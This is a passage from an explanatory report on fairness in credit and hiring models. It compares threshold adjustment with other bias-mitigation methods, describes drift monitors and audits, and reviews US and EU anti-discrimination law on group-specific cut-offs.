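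This method was tested on skin images with a pre-trained network of about 20 million parameters. The parity gap between skin tones fell from 0.171 to 0.047, and accuracy barely changed, from 74.9% to 74.8%. For age groups, the gap fell from 0.310 to 0.035, but accuracy dropped by 8.9%.

In another test, Huang and colleagues trained an income classifier on people in Michigan and applied it to people in Alabama. It predicted so poorly there that correcting its outputs failed, because moving a threshold can't restore information that the scores have lost. Transforming its inputs kept the gap low with little loss of accuracy. When a health classifier trained on men was applied to women, it kept some of its predictive power, and correcting the outputs worked moderately well.

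Huang and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box, but their method needs its gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would change the score. A lender that receives only scores from an outside company wouldn't normally have the gradients. The lender would also need labelled cases from the new population.

### When to move the threshold instead

| Method | True outcomes needed | Group needed at the decision | Access to the model |
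|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting thresholds to recent scores, for parity | None | Yes | Scores |
| FABBOO | Everyone's | Yes | Trains its own |
| Swapping labels | Everyone's | Only if the model uses it | Training data |
| Artificial cases | Everyone's | Yes, as a feature | Training data |
| Fairness-aware tree | Everyone's | Only if the tree splits on it | Trains its own |
| Naive Bayes counts | Everyone's | Yes, as a feature | Trains its own |
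| Hedge with parity | Loss from the decision made | Yes | Trains its own |
| Transformed inputs | New labelled cases | Optional | Scores and gradients |

Moving the threshold is better when the lender buys its scores, when outcomes arrive late or never, or when the lender has to meet a specific parity limit. The lender can also undo the change immediately, whereas a model trained on swapped labels keeps what it learned from them. If the scores have stopped predicting outcomes, the lender needs a new model or new inputs. Swapping labels or using a fairness-aware tree makes more sense if the lender is not allowed to use group membership when deciding, though both leave larger gaps. CFSMOTE suits a lender that cares more about error rates and treating similar people similarly than about equal acceptance.

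### Adding up small breaches

A lender needs to know when parity is lost, whichever method it uses. Toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 evaluate a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify measures bias in each new window of data and raises an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside a permitted range. But it checks each window separately, so it can miss a small breach that persists.

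A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up the breaches. Narla allows a parity gap of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01, and raises an alert when the accumulated excess passes 0.1. In its standard form, the running total after window $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - 0.11),$$

where $g_t$ is the gap in that window. A steady gap of 0.16 adds 0.05 each time and triggers an alert in the third window. A gap of 0.13 takes six windows, and a gap of 0.105 never triggers one.

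Narla applied the monitor to the 21 combinations of dataset and model from the eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer. After the thresholds were set, a simulated shift steadily moved each gap 60% of the way back to its size before the correction. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two steps of deployment, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another five combinations seven to eight steps into the shift and never flagged the remaining seven.

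The published alert times match a shift lasting ten steps. For one law school model, the gap rises from 0.011 to about 0.20, passes 0.11 at step 6 and triggers the alert at step 8. For logistic regression on the student data, the gap rises from 0.010 to only 0.13, and the accumulated excess is about 0.03 when the simulation stops. If the gap had stayed at 0.13, the alert would have come four steps after that. So the student-data model was "never flagged" partly because of how long Narla ran the test.

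All five combinations that the monitor caught during the shift use the same law school data, and the size of each shift depends on how much the thresholds had corrected. The results therefore show how the monitor behaves but not which models lose parity in practice. Some of the early alerts reflect very small groups or thresholds fitted on the training data. Correcting for those problems brings three of the nine flagged gaps below 0.1.

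In practice, a monitor must also allow for sampling error. Suppose the true gap stays at the permitted 0.1 and acceptance rates are near one half. With 100 decisions per group in each window, a standard approximation puts the first false alert after about nine windows on average. With 1,000 per group, false alerts are much rarer. The slack and the alert level should therefore depend on the window size.

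Moving a threshold also has a drawback, because two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions a few days apart. A lender that refits only after an alert moves its threshold less often than one that can reset it after every case, as FABBOO can, but it lets small gaps last longer.

### Monitors that run beside the model

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, write fairness checks in RTLola, a language for monitoring live streams of events. Their monitor for COMPAS opens a record when a defendant receives a risk score and keeps it for 730 days, the period the score covers, noting whether the defendant reoffends. It then updates the running totals for the defendant's group, deletes the record and compares the groups' error rates. It raises an alert if the rates differ by more than 0.1.

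To avoid false alarms at the start, the monitor adds imaginary cases to each group:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{k + \gamma\kappa}{n + \kappa},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ real cases are positive, $\gamma$ is the expected rate and $\kappa$ is the number of imaginary cases. For the employer who hired one of three candidates from one group and two of three from the other, setting $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 24$ gives estimated rates of 48% and 52%, and the monitor stays silent.

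In a simulation with those settings, it raised no alert for an employer who hired 50% of men and 50% of women. For one who hired 50% of men and 20% of women, it raised alerts continuously from about the 85th time point. On the COMPAS data, Baumeister and colleagues used 100 imaginary cases, and the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants passed the limit less than a month after the first two-year outcomes became final, and stayed above it.

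By then COMPAS had been scoring defendants for two years without a result from the monitor, whereas a statistical parity check could have started at once. The monitor also counts everyone since the start, so it reacts slowly, like other cumulative measures.

The number of imaginary cases and the alert limit need tuning. Baumeister and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds of seminar applications, with 100 applicants in each, and compared a random lottery with a rule that tried to give women and men equal acceptance rates. With a limit of 0.1 and 80 imaginary cases, the lottery triggered 187 times as many alerts as the equalizing rule, but with 30 imaginary cases, only about six times as many. The lottery isn't biased, so its alerts came from chance gaps in small numbers of decisions.

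### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An outside auditor has a harder task, because the owner may replace the model during the audit. One earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers on the auditor's test cases, but this restricts the model so much that the owner can hardly update it.

Ajarra and Basu (*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, 2026) instead ask which updates would leave the parity gap unchanged. The model's owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, and a set of models the owner might switch to. A weak audit estimates the gap and finds one model in the set that preserves it, while a strong audit finds all of them. Both must be accurate to within a chosen margin with a chosen probability.

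They prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite set of models. For infinite sets, the sample size needed for a weak audit depends on the SP dimension, a new measure of how varied the models' parity gaps can be. If the set is too flexible, a strong audit is impossible with any number of cases.

A standard calculation shows why a finite set is manageable. To estimate the parity gaps of $m$ known models to within $\epsilon$, all at once and with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

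$$n = \frac{2\ln(4m/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

cases per group. For a margin of 5 points and a probability of 95%, one model needs about 3,500 cases per group and a thousand models need about 9,000. None of these cases needs a true outcome.

If the owner keeps its scores and changes only the thresholds, the auditor needs no extra cases, because by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality the same 3,500 cases per group cover every possible pair of thresholds at once. A retrained model produces new scores, so the auditor must run it on the sample again. Neither calculation allows for drift in the applicants, and a gap-preserving update also keeps a gap that was already unfair.

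## Objections to different cut-offs for different groups, and the law

Many critics think a lender shouldn't use separate thresholds for different groups, even if an auditor can verify that they treat the groups equally on some measure, and much of American law forbids them. Under the parity rule in the four-score example, the lender gave loans to 150 protected applicants with a 40% chance of repaying and refused 200 other applicants with the same chance.

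### The same score and a different decision

Dwork and colleagues put the intuition behind this complaint into a formula in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Individual fairness, as they define it, means treating similar people similarly. A decision rule $M$ gives person $x$ a probability of acceptance $M(x)$, and for every pair of people it must satisfy

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x,y),$$

where $d(x,y)$ measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the decision. If $d$ is the difference in score, two applicants at 0.4 have a distance of 0, yet the lender accepts one and refuses the other.

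A single threshold fails this test as well. With a threshold of 0.5, applicants scoring 0.499 and 0.501 are almost identical but get opposite decisions. Only a lottery whose odds rise gradually with the score would pass. Critics of group thresholds therefore tend to rely on a weaker principle, that people with the same score should get the same decision, which a single threshold satisfies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe this as holding everyone to the same standard, irrespective of race.

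The disagreement is then about whether applicants with equal scores are equally qualified. Dwork and colleagues imagine a group that steers its most talented students into engineering and its weaker ones into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. A recruiter who looks for finance students in both populations will pick the group's weaker students, and can avoid this only by knowing who belongs to the group. Fish and colleagues' tampering test raises the same problem, because a common cut-off would have held the group with the altered labels to a stricter standard.

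This reply needs evidence about which way the score errs. Among Americans with a credit score of 650, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than White ones, so a lender who wanted the same expected repayment from everyone would set a higher cut-off for Black borrowers. The size of the correction that measurement error justifies may also differ from the size that produces parity. The two sizes matched in the tampering test only because the groups were otherwise alike.

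### Bad choices behind equal rates

Another objection is that parity in acceptance rates depends only on how many people in each group are accepted, not on which ones, so even random relabelling can achieve it. Threshold adjustment largely avoids this problem because it accepts people with higher scores first within each group. A lender can also require that nobody in the protected group loses a loan because of the change. But if the score barely separates good and bad risks in one group, lowering that group's cut-off accepts additional members almost at random.

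### Error rates as a symptom

Some researchers accept that unequal error rates matter but object to making equal rates the target. Accurate scores and a single cut-off can also produce unequal rates, so these researchers treat a gap as a reason to investigate. The lender might find bad labels, missing features or too few records from the group, and fix those.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticizes methods that shrink a measured gap while ignoring what caused it and what correcting it will do. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest changing the options available as well as the cut-off. A court could offer released defendants services that reduce reoffending, or replace detention with supervision in the community.

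The college warning system supports this objection, since closing a gap measured on 18 students probably changed thousands of predictions. But finding the cause of a gap can take years, and lenders refuse people loans in the meantime. Adjusting the threshold can act as a stopgap because the lender can reverse it at once, though closing the gap may also remove the pressure to find its cause.

### Keeping the group out of sight

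Many designers have tried to avoid this argument by using the protected attribute only during training. Training penalizes unequal results between groups, but the finished model does not take the attribute as an input. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes. The two terms in the title come from American law. Treatment disparity means handling members of different groups differently, and impact disparity means that the results differ between groups.

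If other features reveal the group completely, a powerful enough model can infer the group and in effect apply a different threshold to each one. Designers would then have an incentive to add features that predict the group and nothing else. If the features reveal the group only partly, the model favours people who look like typical members of the group.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and past hiring had depended only on experience. The data also included hair length, and women had longer hair on average. (The printed formulas give men the longer hair, but the text and results give it to women.) They trained a classifier with a published method that penalizes unequal hiring rates, and it brought the rates close to parity by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or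 more years of experience, who would have had about a 99% chance of being hired under the old process, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

A more realistic test used about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by marking 25% of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one classifier normally and one with the parity penalty. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, five of the 43 test applicants who lost a place because of the penalty were women, each with a profile more typical of men.

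Five women is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial, but the mechanism is important. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* develops it further. Such a model favours applicants in subfields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalizes those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who enters a male-dominated subfield is then worse off for doing so, which could reinforce the original imbalance.

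Lipton and colleagues also compared the hidden method with open group thresholds on five public datasets, setting the thresholds to match the hidden method's accuracy. The figures give one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, so 100 is parity.

| Data | Ordinary classifier | Group used only in training | Open group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 | 29 | 53 |
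| Bank marketing | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employees leaving | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customers leaving | 49 | 84 | 100 |

The thresholds came closer to parity on all five datasets. On the admissions data they were only slightly closer at equal accuracy (78.3 against 77.6), but the hidden method could not get any closer to parity, while the thresholds reached about 100 by losing less than one more point of accuracy. These results measure how well a method controls a gap more than how much it benefits the protected group, since a positive prediction in the credit data again means default.

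The experiments give strong reason not to assume that a model blind to the group treats people alike. They also support open thresholds on grounds of accountability. A legislator can debate whether one group should need a 37% chance of repayment and another 57%, but would struggle to judge the weight on a penalty term. The score also keeps its meaning, because the adjustment comes after scoring. Lipton and colleagues leave open when favouring a group this way is justified, and note that in some settings people may see it as a form of discrimination.

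### Tests and hiring in the United States

American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group without enough justification. Setting different thresholds for different groups is a form of disparate treatment that designers adopt to avoid disparate impact.

Before 1991, many state employment agencies converted aptitude-test scores into percentiles within each racial group. Applying one cut-off to these percentiles selects the same people as applying separate cut-offs to the raw scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, with no exception for helping a disadvantaged group. An employer who applied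 SDB to a hiring test by race or sex would therefore be breaking the law, and the same probably holds for a hiring model's score.

Physical tests are a partial exception in practice. Police forces and other employers often set different raw standards for men and women so that their pass rates are similar, as a Columbia Law Review article describes. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a case about an FBI test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women, a federal appeals court held that such standards are lawful if they place an equal burden on both sexes.

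Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Department of Labor, archived copy). An employer with the fictional lender's rates of 40% and 70% would fail this test, because 40% is only 57% of 70%. The guidelines cover only employers and others subject to equal employment law (eCFR), so they don't apply to the lender's loan decisions.

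An employer who fails the four-fifths test can't respond by lowering one group's cut-off. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also limits other corrections made after candidates have taken a test. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have qualified. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, which an employer can justify only with strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Employers may still consider the effect on different groups when designing a test.

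Federal agencies have since turned against disparate impact itself. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reports that the office considers it enough for an employer to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines.

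The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, in the same act that banned different cut-offs, so private plaintiffs can still sue over it. The government's retreat from disparate impact reduces the pressure on employers to close gaps, but the ban on using different cut-offs to close them still applies.

### Credit in the United States

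The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, and its amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The official interpretations in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) let a scoring system use age, but add that "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." Lenders may favour elderly applicants but may not count old age against them. A lower cut-off for people under 25, the protected group in the German credit data, would probably be unlawful because it would hold elderly applicants to a stricter standard.

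A lender usually lacks the data to set different cut-offs for different groups anyway. According to the CFPB's manual for bank examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), lenders generally may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include testing their own compliance and monitoring loans secured by property. Lenders are therefore sometimes allowed to use this data to measure a gap between groups, but not to correct it.

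The amendments made three changes that matter here.

- They removed the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, which had been in the rules since 1977. Commenters sent about 64,500 responses, most of them opposed, and the CFPB adopted the change as proposed.
- They narrowed special purpose credit programmes, which let a lender extend credit to a class of people who would otherwise be refused. A for-profit lender could once have justified a lower cut-off for one race or sex this way. It may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.
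- They define disparate treatment to include neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait, if the lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging individuals".

That definition could also cover the hidden methods that Lipton and colleagues criticized. A lender who trains a model to raise one group's acceptance rate through correlated features has arguably chosen proxies to favour that group. Courts haven't settled whether using a parity penalty in training shows that intention.

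The rule faces at least two lawsuits. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second on October 29 on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers. The plaintiffs want the effects test and the credit programmes restored, but winning would not make group thresholds lawful in ordinary lending. Mortgage lenders can also still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, a type of claim the Supreme Court recognized in 2015.

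### Positive action and sensitive data in the European Union

EU law also begins from equal treatment, but allows "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, within limits that the Court of Justice set mainly in cases about women's employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to assess each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one.

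A lower threshold for women in hiring looks most like the Swedish rule, since it automatically selects some women over men with higher scores. Using sex to choose between candidates with about the same score, with a person reviewing each case, is closer to *Marschall*. An employer could also argue that the scores understate women's qualifications, so the women with lower scores aren't less qualified. The cases apply less clearly to loans. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court struck down an exemption that let insurers use sex to set premiums when statistics supported it.

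The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring and hiring systems as high-risk. Under certain conditions, Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets providers of such systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse and access, secures the data and doesn't pass them to others.
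- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Sex and age aren't among these specially protected categories, so a lender can measure a gap between men and women without this permission, though ordinary data protection law still applies. For ethnic origin, the deletion condition suits a one-time correction of a dataset or model but fits badly with group thresholds, which require knowing each applicant's group at every decision. In a stream, the correction is never finished.

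In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Negotiations continued into 2026, so a lender relying on the permission would need to check its current scope and start date in the consolidated text.

### A threshold that moves between applicants

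A threshold that changes during a stream adds unequal treatment between people in the same group. With FABBOO, a protected applicant might get a loan on Tuesday that an identical applicant couldn't get on Monday, because in between the lender learned how one other person's loan turned out. Lenders also change their cut-offs when, for example, interest rates rise, but those changes apply to everyone who applies that day, whereas FABBOO's changes depend on past decisions about other people.

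A rule that keeps adjusting is harder to defend in law than a fixed one. *Ricci* concerned an employer who changed course after seeing results by race, and FABBOO continuously changes its decisions after seeing results by group. The Supreme Court's rulings in favour of voluntary affirmative action, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), still stand, although the EEOC withdrew its guidance on such plans in the summer of 2026 (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). But in *Weber* the Court approved a temporary plan to remove an imbalance, whereas an algorithm that holds cumulative parity for as long as the stream runs is closer to a plan that maintains a balance indefinitely. In Europe, a lender would struggle to show that a correction is proportionate if it is triggered by a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point, which is FABBOO's default tolerance.

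American credit rules require lenders to revalidate a scoring system often enough to keep it statistically sound, for example by comparing recent applicants with the population it was built on, and to adjust it if it no longer predicts risk. A lender can therefore respond to drift by refitting the scores or changing the cut-off for all applicants, but not by setting separate cut-offs by race or sex.

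Refused applicants are also entitled to an explanation. An American lender must notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either give specific reasons or tell them how to get them. Under Regulation B, telling someone that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders usually list the features that lowered the score, but an applicant whom last week's cut-off would have accepted was refused because the cut-off rose. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to automated credit decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

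A lender can explain or defend an old decision only if it can reconstruct the rule it used. Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer application records for 25 months. FABBOO overwrites its four counters and its threshold as it runs, so a lender can't use them to recover the cut-off for a past day. For each decision, the lender would need to store the score, the model version, the threshold for each group, and the counts that produced those thresholds. It would also need to record its reasons for choosing the measure, the tolerance and the counting period.

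Where group thresholds are lawful, the lender could limit changes to announced dates, such as the start of each month, and cap the size of each change. Everyone in a group who applied in the same month would then face the same cut-off, although small gaps between groups would last longer than with FABBOO.
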